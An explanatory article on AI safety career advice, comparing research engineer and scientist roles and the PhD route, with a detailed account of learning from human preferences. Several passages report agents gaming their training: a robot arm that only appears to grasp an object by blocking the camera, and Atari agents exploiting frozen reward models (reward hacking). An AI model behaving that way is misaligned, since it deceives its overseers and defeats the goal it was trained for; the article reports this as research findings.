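# Research engineering and research science in career advice on AI safety

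## The two kinds of job and how advisers compare them

Technical AI safety research is the search for ways to stop AI systems from doing things their makers and users do not want. It includes developing methods for training models to follow people's intentions, tests that reveal dangerous behaviour before release, and tools for working out what goes on inside neural networks. Many people who do this work are either research scientists or research engineers. Research scientists choose research questions and lead work on them, and often have a PhD. Research engineers build, run and debug a team's experiments, and usually do not have a PhD. For years, career advice in the field has focused on which of the two jobs a newcomer should aim for.

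The largest employers include frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR also hire, as do university groups at Berkeley, Cambridge and elsewhere. The British government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests models from several labs. The field is small. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, estimates that about 300 people were working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022, with most of the jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

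Some AI safety research is theoretical and consists of proofs, mathematical frameworks, and careful reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. The rest is empirical, which means training and testing real models. The choice between research scientist and research engineer arises almost entirely in empirical work, because theorists have few experiments for engineers to run.

### What the jobs consist of

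In *PhD or programming?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), two engineers describe their days. Daniel Ziegler had been a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team for about four months. He spent around ten hours a day in the office and took weekends off. Most of that time went on writing machine-learning code in Python, running it on many tasks and with many settings, looking at the results, then fixing a bug or changing something and running it again. Experiments take time to finish, so he tried to keep two pieces of work going and switch to one while the other ran, which he was still learning to manage.

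Catherine Olsson, then a research software engineer at the research group Google Brain, also kept her uninterrupted hours for code. She too liked to have two projects, one where she knew what to build and only had to put in the hours, and a looser one of prototypes, reading and conversations. She spent about one day a week on policy and outreach. She helped groups inside Google work out how to apply its security and privacy principles, and she went to outside workshops that wanted someone who understood attacks on machine-learning systems.

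Ziegler, who was an engineer and not a research scientist, guessed that "maybe 75%" of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as his own. The rest was keeping up with the literature and coming up with new directions, which is the work people tend to associate with the title. On that guess, a scientist spends nearly four days of a five-day week on coding and experiments. This is one engineer's impression of a team of about six, and he attributed the overlap to how empirical the field was at the time.

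A more recent description is the UK AI Security Institute's advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026. The post is on a team that studies whether tests of AI systems stay reliable when models can recognise that they are being tested. Scientists on the team propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write up the work. They also critique and improve their colleagues' writing. Engineers scale up and automate experiments, and build tools that speed up everyone else's work. The Institute expects scientists to have research taste (the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing), to write good research proposals and to be able to write experiment code. It expects engineers to write production-quality code and to have a sense of what researchers need.

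A software engineer on a safety team works one step further from the research question. When Wiblin and Harris spoke to Ziegler, OpenAI's safety team had just opened such a post, which required no machine-learning experience. The tasks he listed were building a website to collect training data from people, making the team's code run faster, and managing the growing number of experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advert, for the team that builds its shared tools, describes similar work. One week the engineer might add a feature to Inspect, the Institute's open-source testing framework, so that a model can write and run code in a sealed-off environment. Another week they might get a new kind of model to run on the Institute's servers, or find out why a test broke after a lab changed its software during an evaluation.

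In its 2026 adverts, the AI Security Institute requires both scientists and engineers to supervise AI agents and check their output, a duty that neither Ziegler nor Olsson mentioned.

### Why titles mislead

Few employers separate the two jobs as clearly as the Institute does, and even the Institute says it will take people anywhere between the two. Applicants mark which job they lean towards. The Institute advertises the same overall pay scale, £65,000 to £145,000, for scientists, research engineers and software engineers.

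Anthropic combines the two titles in one post. For *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, the company looks for someone who could describe themselves as "both a scientist and an engineer". The duties include building tools, running experiments, and contributing ideas and text to papers, with a single salary range of $315,000 to $340,000. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic was advertising much the same post, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), at $350,000.

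OpenAI prefers the title "researcher", which does little to distinguish the two kinds of job. Its *Researcher, Alignment Science* post is for a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist" who will design experiments, train models, work on research infrastructure and publish. For another safety post, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, the company wants "strong executors" and accepts people whose strength is research engineering, even if they have not worked on safety before, a profile most advisers would call an engineer's.

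Google DeepMind still advertises the two titles separately, but its safety team gives the distinction little weight. In *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* (2026), team members write that they think of the job as "member of technical staff", a catch-all title common at AI companies, with some people leaning more towards engineering and others more towards science. The first duty listed in Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) is to research new alignment methods, which sounds like a scientist's job. The company adds that it also has openings for research scientists and software engineers, depending on background, so someone who applies to be a research engineer could be hired under either of those titles instead.

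Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that a job title often only approximates a person's strengths on the day they join. She advised asking each employer what the person hired will actually do.

The one firm difference between the two jobs used to be the PhD, which DeepMind required of research scientists but not of research engineers, according to Rogers-Smith (2022) in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. The company no longer insists on one for the safety jobs it has advertised recently. In *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, Shah (2025) told applicants that they could become research scientists without a PhD if they could show comparable research skill. Shah leads the team, so this counts as policy. The minimum in Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. For a more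 senior safety job in June 2026, Google (2026) asked for a PhD "or equivalent practical experience", along with six years in the field and at least one publication.

Sometimes the engineering post is the one that mentions an advanced degree. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026) lists a master's degree or PhD among its preferred qualifications, while the Loss of Control post for a scientist lists no advanced degree. The scientist must have worked in a frontier AI research and development environment, which would rule out most people who have just finished a doctorate.

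### Leads and contributors

Because job titles are such a poor guide, advisers often distinguish research leads from research contributors instead. Shah drew this distinction in *FAQ* (Shah, 2021), and Charlie Rogers-Smith copied most of it into his guide the following year. A research lead proposes and directs projects, and is valuable mainly for choosing them well. A research contributor works on a team to carry out projects that other people have proposed, and is valuable mainly for getting things done quickly.

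In Rogers-Smith's profiles of empirical roles, a lead needs strong research taste and strong knowledge of both alignment and machine learning, but only moderate programming skill. A contributor needs strong programming skill, with moderate research taste and moderate knowledge of alignment. Nobody can completely separate the two kinds of work, because a lead who cannot run an experiment will misjudge what is feasible, and a contributor constantly makes small research decisions. Ziegler, for example, mostly built what OpenAI's scientists had thought up, but often decided for himself which experiment to run next.

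Much of the time, a "lead" is a scientist and a "contributor" is an engineer, but the roles don't always match the job titles. According to Rogers-Smith, both scientists and engineers at DeepMind could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and collaborators that it was worth doing, though the company expected this only of scientists. Shah described a similar arrangement in 2025, in which team members generally chose their own work as long as they could convince him of its value and find enough colleagues to join. At a lab with a single job title, the title doesn't distinguish leads from contributors. A scientist who joins someone else's large project may also spend a year as a contributor.

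The distinction does loosely track training. Rogers-Smith's main reason for drawing it is that most people who end up choosing and leading projects have PhDs, even where no employer requires one. But his guide counted ten people without PhDs who, in April 2022, were doing work best described as a lead's and clearly deserved funding. He also thought the boundary between research and engineering was disappearing at some labs.

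### How advisers weigh the choice

80,000 Hours thinks that lead roles probably do more good, but that a person's impact in any of these roles depends mostly on personal fit, meaning how well they are likely to do compared with others who might take the role. Suppose a programmer can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours but rarely has an idea for a new experiment. They would meet a rough test that DeepMind once gave for its research engineers, but their lack of ideas suggests they would be a middling lead. Rogers-Smith puts so much weight on fit because he believes impact is heavy-tailed, with the best people in a field accounting for a large share of what it achieves. On that view, a great engineer does more than a mediocre scientist, and someone who would be mediocre at both should probably look outside technical research.

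Career capital is the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. A graduate who spends two years as a machine-learning engineer at a company with no safety team does little for safety in that time, but gains practice debugging models, colleagues who can vouch for their work, and enough savings to live on during a job search. 80,000 Hours warns that many people will need to build career capital before moving into AI safety, though it has seen exceptionally talented people make the move from other quantitative fields in under a year.

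A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits a field's output, so that adding more of it helps most. Shah, who was trying to recruit at the time, wrote that his team was much shorter of people than of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. He guessed that increasing staff by a given percentage, up to 25%, would do about ten times as much good as increasing compute by the same percentage. Jobs are still hard to get, which 80,000 Hours blames on a lack of managers. If that is right, a team can badly need staff and still turn good applicants away because nobody has time to supervise them. Advisers then consider replaceability, which is how well someone else would have done the job.

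### Who gives the advice

Many of the advisers play some part in hiring. 80,000 Hours employs no safety researchers, but it does much of what a recruiter does by offering free one-to-one calls, introducing people to others in the field and sometimes helping candidates find jobs or funding. At MATS, a training programme, newcomers carry out a research project under an experienced mentor, sometimes one from the labs. In the year before Shah's 2025 post, about ten members of his team did substantial outside mentoring, through MATS and other arrangements, and supervised around 50 researchers. The AI Security Institute counts time at MATS in a scientist's favour.

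BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, republished Rogers-Smith's guide with minor updates by Adam Jones. Individuals have also written many posts on the subject. One, *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, by a practitioner in Christchurch, New Zealand, calls BlueDot's technical course a good starting point and warns readers to allow about a year for retraining and job hunting. Another, *AGI safety career advice*, collects the answers its author most often gives to people who ask.

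Shah is both an adviser and an employer. In his 2025 recruitment post, he sent applicants to his own career FAQ and called his high opinion of the team "incredibly biased". When Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, the published summary included a note that Google DeepMind had some open roles. Shah has also influenced other advisers. Rogers-Smith took the distinction between leads and contributors from him, and 80,000 Hours drew on Rogers-Smith's guide for its own article, which Shah and two others reviewed. So when these advisers agree about the two roles, they are largely repeating one source.

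## Before late 2018: the PhD as the standard route

Until November 2018, the usual advice to people who asked how to work on AI safety was to get a PhD, preferably in machine learning. Much of this advice came from Jan Leike, who did a PhD in machine learning at the Australian National University, spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then joined DeepMind's safety team. He wrote the reading guide that 80,000 Hours published in 2016, was one of the experts it consulted for its 2017 profile of AI risk, and went on its podcast in March 2018 to explain how to get a job like his.

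### What the early guides recommended

The earliest guide, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), was the least strict about requiring a PhD. 80,000 Hours spoke to academics, managers at AI companies and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit known for mathematical work on AI risk, and concluded that a PhD was "a natural next step, but can sometimes be skipped".

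Eight months later, Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, called a PhD "usually a prerequisite" for a job as a researcher. He recommended a degree in mathematics and computer science, a paper at an international conference by the end of a master's, and then a PhD in machine learning, statistics or a closely related field. He advised students to become competent in their own area first and turn to safety in the last year or two.

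In June 2017 Richard Batty wrote a career review for 80,000 Hours, *Machine Learning PhDs*, which took the same line on research jobs. Anyone who wanted one, in a university or a company, would need a PhD. For most other jobs, even at Google, a master's was enough and the extra years were probably a waste. Batty suggested that readers who did not want to be researchers, or had little chance of succeeding as one, consider data science, software engineering, quantitative trading or founding a company. Software engineering was on that list as an alternative to research, and he did not present it as a way to work on safety. (The page now mentions two people who left their PhDs and quickly found engineering jobs, but 80,000 Hours added that after interviewing them in late 2018.)

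The following month, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Dario Amodei, one of the two people then working on safety at OpenAI, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The published summary calls a machine-learning PhD the most natural way in, but adds that people could switch from other subjects, as Amodei had from physics.

In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike said that research engineers did not strictly need a PhD, but that they had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and follow the research. He still recommended a PhD to anyone in a position to do one.

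Leike and Amodei disagreed about how to tell whether research would suit you. Amodei's test was to build a model from a recent paper, get it working quickly, and see whether you enjoyed it. Leike cared more about whether people thought about unsolved questions in their spare time and could explain new ideas clearly. He pointed out that DeepMind had research engineers to build and tune models, which left its researchers free for conceptual questions. A strong engineer with no PhD therefore looks like a promising researcher by Amodei's test, without having shown the aptitude for conceptual work that Leike looked for.

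### A review that is newer than it looks

80,000 Hours ranked research science and research engineering most clearly in its AI safety researcher review. It advised readers to aim for a job at a top research centre and eventually to lead research there. The usual first step was a PhD in machine learning at a good school. It called engineering "a good alternative" for those who did not want to be research scientists, although engineers would have less influence over a team's goals.

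*AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021) dates from 2021, although it sounds like advice from before 2018. The copy on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is a link post from November 2021, and a bibliography on the same site dates Todd's article on AI safety technical research to October 2021. The contents fit those dates, since the review recommends Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, and describes Ziegler leaving his PhD for OpenAI. It also recommends Rogers-Smith's guide, so somebody must have edited it again in 2022 or later.

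The advice had earlier versions. The review links to a separate one from 2015, and *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (80,000 Hours, 2018) listed technical safety research second among ten priority paths. Todd may have built on that article. Either way, the review is better evidence that the preference for PhDs survived into the 2020s than of what people heard in 2017. Although the review favours PhDs, none of the three people it profiles who entered the field had finished one.

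### The reasons for a PhD

The simplest reason to get a PhD was that employers asked for one. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that researchers usually needed a PhD, with a few exceptions. Some people left a PhD halfway for an industry lab, and others got similar experience from the Google Brain Residency, a year of deep-learning research at Google. But Leike warned in his syllabus that applicants were more likely to get into a top graduate school than the residency.

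This was decisive for someone who wanted to be a researcher at DeepMind, but as a rule for the whole field it rested on very few jobs. The field was so small that the hiring preferences of one or two teams could easily become the career advice given to everyone. In 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of AI risk, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety and that global spending on it would be $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015. When Wiblin visited OpenAI, it had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks.

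Leike also argued that DeepMind's safety team most lacked people who had a machine-learning PhD, or equivalent experience, and who wanted to work on safety. He thought the shortage of people was so much worse than the shortage of money that donors didn't need to worry about giving more. He was recruiting at the time, but others had the same impression. Wiblin's profile described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, and 80,000 Hours had heard in 2015 that some organisations found it harder to identify good researchers than to raise money.

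The scarcity was probably real, but a PhD was a slow way to address it. Someone who read the interview and applied to American programs that winter would have been ready for a job in about 2024. The argument was much stronger for people who already had a machine-learning PhD, or had nearly finished one, and could be persuaded to switch to safety.

The best argument for a PhD was the research training it provided. Leike said DeepMind cared about the skills that came with a PhD, not the PhD itself. People could learn machine learning from online courses, free papers and open-source software, but he thought none of these taught research. *Computer Science PhD*, a review by 80,000 Hours, quoted the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who thought a PhD forces students to learn how to pick good problems and develop a taste for them. A field of under 100 people badly needs this skill because it has few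 established questions for newcomers to take up.

Still, PhD students do not choose their own questions from the start. Leike's syllabus advised undergraduates to write their thesis on a topic that interested their supervisor, because pursuing their own ideas was risky and usually meant less supervision. This is sensible advice for beginners, but it delays their practice in setting a research direction. Much of the earlier training is in carrying out projects, which people can also learn in a job.

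The shortage of safety projects also favoured the PhD, though the advisers did not spell this out. For research problems, Leike's syllabus pointed students to just four papers:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and others
- *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein
- *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell and others
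- *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor and others

Two of the four came from MIRI. The syllabus then listed 19 research groups where students could apply for internships or PhDs. Fifteen were at universities or academic institutes, and the rest were DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab and OpenAI. Most of the 19 were ordinary machine-learning groups, and Leike told students to check how each group's research related to their interests.

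So a newcomer could rarely join a safety team and be given work. They could work alone, but Leike had seen people try that early on and thought they tended not to succeed. Or they could learn to do research in an ordinary machine-learning group and apply the skill to safety later. He thought they would lose little by this, because he saw safety problems as machine-learning problems that needed the same tools. He also thought people worried too much about contributing to general AI progress in the meantime, and that many moved into safety before they had the skills.

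But the lack of projects was a problem for PhD students too. Few groups worked on safety, so few professors could supervise research on it. 80,000 Hours recommended looking for a university with a safety research group, but in 2017 most universities didn't have one. A student elsewhere would spend several years learning to judge which questions mattered in some other part of machine learning, and hope that this judgement carried over to safety.

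The final argument for a PhD was that it left good fallback options. A graduate who did not get a safety job could go into AI policy or take a well-paid job in industry, and Leike did not expect anyone who did well in a machine-learning PhD to be short of options. This was true in 2018, but it is a weak reason to choose the PhD over engineering, because the salary figures 80,000 Hours cited, with a median of $150,000, were for machine-learning engineers and included jobs that required only a bachelor's or master's degree.

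### What the PhD cost

80,000 Hours advised PhD applicants to have one or two publications by the end of their previous degree, or at the very least a completed research paper, which it considered important enough to delay graduating for. Grades mattered less, but the targets were still high: a grade-point average of about 3.6 at an American university, or a first or a high upper second at a British one. Applicants to American universities also needed to score around the 95th percentile on the quantitative part of the GRE, the standard entrance test.

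80,000 Hours' reporting suggested that PhD admission was getting harder, though it didn't estimate the odds. Many departments had received a record number of applications in 2017. At MIT, about 700 students signed up for the introductory machine-learning course, and the professor set extra homework to drive some of them away. Leike added that many senior academics had left for industry, so there were fewer professors to train the growing number of students.

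The advisers' rough tests of ability were also demanding. In 2015 and 2017, 80,000 Hours suggested that technical safety research might suit people who could do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or a similar subject. In its 2021 review, it asked whether you could get into a top-five school in machine learning, but said this was not a requirement.

At the time, an American PhD took five or six years. A British one usually took four, and Leike estimated three or four for Europe. But European universities often required a master's degree first, so the total time was similar. 80,000 Hours warned that people who dropped out lost most of the value of the degree. Leike was less worried, since students in the United States could leave with a master's after about two years.

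PhD students were poorly paid. Median stipends for computer science students in 2014 ranged from $17,000 to $29,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours. A machine-learning engineer at the 25th percentile, a fairer comparison for a new graduate than the median, earned $117,000 in 2017. On these figures, a student gave up roughly $90,000 to $100,000 a year before tax, or around half a million dollars over the PhD. This estimate is rough, because the two figures are three years apart and not everyone who could get into a PhD could have got such a job.

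Many PhD graduates did not become researchers. Of those who finished computer science PhDs in North America in 2013–14, under 10% went into tenure-track posts, and only about half got a research position of any kind straight away. 80,000 Hours thought it unclear whether the degree was worth it for the bottom half of candidates, and recommended it mainly to people who expected to be in the top 30%. Its *Career review academic research* (2018) cites a similarly low figure for science, engineering and health PhDs as a whole, with less than 15% in tenure-track posts within three years of graduating. Machine learning graduates probably did better than these averages by 2018, because companies were competing to hire them.

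The advice could also change before the student finished. A reader who applied in the winter after Batty's review came out would have started in autumn 2018 and graduated in 2023 or 2024. In August 2023, a commenter on Todd's Forum post quoted a newer podcast interview in which Leike said of the machine-learning PhD, "I don't think you need that at all." He doubted that people only then thinking of starting one would have enough time.

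### Little for engineers to build

Another reason the early guides neglected engineers was that much of the safety work at the time was mathematical or conceptual. In *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, 80,000 Hours described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics. Leike's syllabus included game theory and, as less directly relevant subjects, formal logic and complexity theory. He told undergraduates to choose mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied courses, and to write a theoretical thesis. He also told Wiblin and Harris that one of MIRI's main research programmes, on the design of highly reliable agents, called for something like a PhD in logic.

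This was already changing. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented a new project on making systems like those of the time behave as intended. Leike had gone to Oxford to do theory, but by 2018 he thought empirical work was more valuable, partly because so few people had tried it. He expected many of the field's technical researchers to be working in machine learning within a few years.

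## 2017 to 2018: why learning from human preferences needed engineers

One of Leike's empirical projects at DeepMind was a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) presented the method as joint work between OpenAI and DeepMind. The idea is simple, but implementing it took several pieces of software that had to run together and could fail without anyone noticing.

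The method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a higher reward. Programmers normally write the rule that sets the reward. In a video game they can use the score, but it is hard to write a good rule for scrambling an egg. An agent trained on a rough rule may earn a high reward while doing something its makers never wanted. Christiano and colleagues replaced the rule with a person who watches the agent and picks the better of two attempts.

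### How the method works

The agent starts by acting at random. The software shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour at a time, each one to two seconds long. The person chooses the better clip, marks the two as equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair.

A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number, and the agent trains to maximise the total, as it would the score in a game. While the agent trains and its behaviour changes, the person compares new clips and the reward model learns from those comparisons.

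The new clips were essential. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal because it had no examples of what a more skilled agent does. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

To fit the reward model, the researchers needed a formula that links its numbers to people's choices. Add up the numbers for clip A and call the total $R_A$, then do the same for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

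$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss for each comparison measures how badly the prediction fits the person's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

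If the person chose A, $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. If they chose B, the values swap, and for a tie both are one half. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of the losses over all comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If they choose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training lowers A's total and raises B's. Training changes both totals in proportion to the error in the predicted probability, so the unexpected choice moves them almost three times as much as the expected one (0.73 against 0.27).

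People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, so the researchers assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. In this example, the assumption only lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. It matters more when the totals are far apart. With a gap of 10, a single wrong answer would produce a loss of about 10 without the assumption and about 3 with it.

Only the difference between the totals affects the prediction. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so the comparisons cannot determine whether rewards should be around 1 or around 100. The agent's training is sensitive to this, so the researchers rescaled the reward model's output to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, a step called reward normalisation.

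### What the experiments found

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards. With 700 comparisons per task, agents without access to the real reward performed nearly as well as agents trained on it.

The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. The researchers also used a simulated judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher real reward. Agents trained on 3,300 of its comparisons matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but fell short on Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro,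 the agent trained on human feedback beat the standard algorithm, because people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car.

Each result with human judges came from a single run, compared with three or five runs for the simulated judge. The human result on any one task is therefore weak evidence, though the pattern across 15 tasks is more convincing.

The best-known result is a backflip by the simulated hopping robot, a task with no ready-made reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a working but less elegant one. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for this task, so the result does not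 show that outsiders could have taught the backflip as quickly.

People could also mistake a failure for a success. In one task, a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. Neither figure includes the time of the people who built the system.

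### The software behind it

The researchers needed a website where contractors could compare thousands of clips. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and used the arrow keys to answer, usually in three to five seconds. They had written instructions for every task and had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. Sometimes the server ran out of clips, and anyone who waited more than a couple of minutes had to message "@tom", presumably Tom Brown, the paper's third author. The robot's progress on the hopping task was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

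The team also had to edit the games and simulations. Atari games display the score, and a reward model could learn to read it, so the researchers covered it with a black rectangle. Some simulations restarted whenever the robot fell over. The researchers removed these restarts because they would have revealed that falling was bad.

The hardest part to design was probably the communication between programs that run at different speeds. Matthew Rahtz, who later rebuilt the system on his own, explains his solution in the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*. The agent produces clips much faster than anyone can judge them, so his program discards most of them rather than make the agent wait. Human judgements are scarce, so the labelling program waits until it has passed each one on. The agent and the program that trains the reward model each hold a copy of that model, and updates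 to one copy have to reach the other while both programs are running.

OpenAI's *gathering human feedback* describes a public version of the code with a reward model, an example agent and a labelling website, which came to under 1,000 lines of Python excluding the agents. An experienced programmer could write that much in a few weeks, but finding out whether it worked was much harder.

### Why reinforcement-learning bugs are hard to see

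Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, told newcomers that broken reinforcement-learning code "almost always fails silently". The program finishes without an error message, but the agent never learns the task. The same thing happens when the settings are poor, the run is unlucky or the idea is wrong, so the programmer cannot tell from the result that there is a bug. The agent also generates its own training data, so a small early mistake can change all the data it learns from later.

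When OpenAI's agent was playing the submarine game Seaquest badly, the programmers eventually looked at the images it was receiving. They had converted the screen to greyscale with the wrong setting for green, which made the fish disappear. OpenAI (2017) also checked ten popular reimplementations of published algorithms and found that six had contained subtle bugs, some of which inflated the reported scores.

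These bugs can take a long time to find. In *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, Winter (2021) describes spending more than a month tracing a severe drop in performance to one input he had forgotten to rescale.

OpenAI advised comparing every agent with one that acts at random, since random play can look like early learning, and viewing the game exactly as the agent receives it. Achiam recommended starting with tasks simple enough to test in under five minutes, recording as many statistics as possible and watching videos of the agent. The videos matter because a respectable score can be misleading. For example, an agent can score about 130 on a simulated swimming task by curling up and flailing.

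Preference learning makes bugs harder to find, because when the agent fails, the fault may be in the agent, the reward model, the labels or the connections between them.

### Rahtz's reproduction

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) gives the most detailed account of this work. Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project to improve his machine-learning skills. He expected it to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took eight. Other commitments caused much of the delay, but debugging also took far longer than he had planned. Getting the system to move a dot to the centre of a square, a supposedly simple task, took four times as long as writing the first version.

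Rahtz lost a couple of months to one bug. He had forgotten to normalise the images he used to train the reward model, and had also made a mistake in normalising the rewards. He saw no sign of either problem, because the reward model still predicted preferences accurately. The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain how a reward model can rank the right clip higher in nearly every pair and still give the agent rewards on the wrong scale. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of normalisation. Rahtz found the cause almost by accident, after asking why a change that should have made little difference had helped so much.

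He found another bug while tidying up the code. The reward model used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising examples. Both clips in a pair should have gone through the same reduced network, but his program sent them through different ones. When he fixed this, training stopped working altogether, although the reward model's accuracy looked unchanged. A third bug, in code that ran several tasks at once, went unnoticed for several months because its only symptom was a small, gradual slowdown.

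Each run could take ten hours, so Rahtz could not debug in his usual way, by changing something and checking the result within seconds. He had to think longer before each run, sometimes several days, and keep detailed notes on what he had tried. Late in the project, he discovered that settings he had thought were fine worked in only one of three runs, so from then on he had to repeat every experiment.

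He spent about $850 on cloud computing, which bought 442 hours on graphics processors and 7,700 processor-core hours. At Christiano and colleagues' prices, the same money would have paid for 34 Atari runs. He also had free use of his university's machines.

His agent learned to centre the dot, play Pong and keep level with other cars in Enduro. He left out several features of the original, including the gradual reduction in how often the system requested comparisons and the 10% allowance for human error, which he was not sure how to implement. This is one person's experience, and he was learning the subject as he went, so a professional would probably have finished sooner. But unlike the original team, he had the published paper to work from and knew that the method could succeed.

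### Seeds and code details

Rahtz's one-in-three success rate was not unusual. Reinforcement learning programs use random numbers to set up the network and choose actions, and a number called the seed determines which ones they get. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages were far enough apart to pass a statistical test for a difference between algorithms (p = 0.0016).

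There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so an unlucky division can make the problem look worse than it usually is. Still, researchers often relied on groups this small. *How Many Random Seeds* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Results also depended on the choice of code. Henderson and colleagues compared three published versions of TRPO, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used for their robots. With the same settings, the running robot's average score was 1,939 with the original code, 834 with another group's version and 205 with OpenAI's. A researcher who compared a new method with the weakest version could report a large improvement that came entirely from the choice of code. With a different algorithm, changing only the size of one network lowered the average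 score from 2,201 to −1,180.

A safety team therefore had to run every experiment several times and know its code in detail before drawing a conclusion. This remains standard advice, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells readers to use multiple seeds.

### The Atari follow-up

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a paper from DeepMind and OpenAI, extended the method. An expert first played each game, and the agent learned to imitate those demonstrations before anyone compared clips. This helped most in games that an agent rarely solves by random exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone had produced no progress.

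The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from a simulated judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and became better than humans at Pong and Enduro. Human judges did clearly worse than the simulated one in three games. The human judges tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in promising directions, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

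Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents against them. In three games, the new agents exploited flaws in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, a failure called reward hacking. It did not persist when people kept comparing new clips, because they could mark down the bad behaviour as soon as it became common. The labelling system therefore had to keep working throughout training.

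### Which work needed a scientist

Deciding to use comparisons took scientific judgement. Christiano and colleagues had found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but they also tested how well a reward model could learn from scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, and neither method was consistently better on Atari. Choosing the tests also took judgement. The team began with tasks that had a real reward, so that they could measure success, and only then tried the backflip. They also chose to test what happened when they froze the reward model, which took little extra code and revealed a serious weakness.

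Building the labelling website, getting the programs to communicate, repeating the runs and recording statistics were engineering work. Someone could do all of it well without having an opinion on whether preference learning was a promising approach to AI safety.

Other tasks needed both engineering and science. Someone had to realise that the reward model might use the score shown on the screen, which would affect what the experiment showed, and then someone had to black the score out. The team chose the length of the clips by measuring how long people took to judge them. Very short clips were inefficient because people needed time to work out what was happening. Debugging also needed both, because a failed run could result from a mistake in the code or a flaw in the idea.

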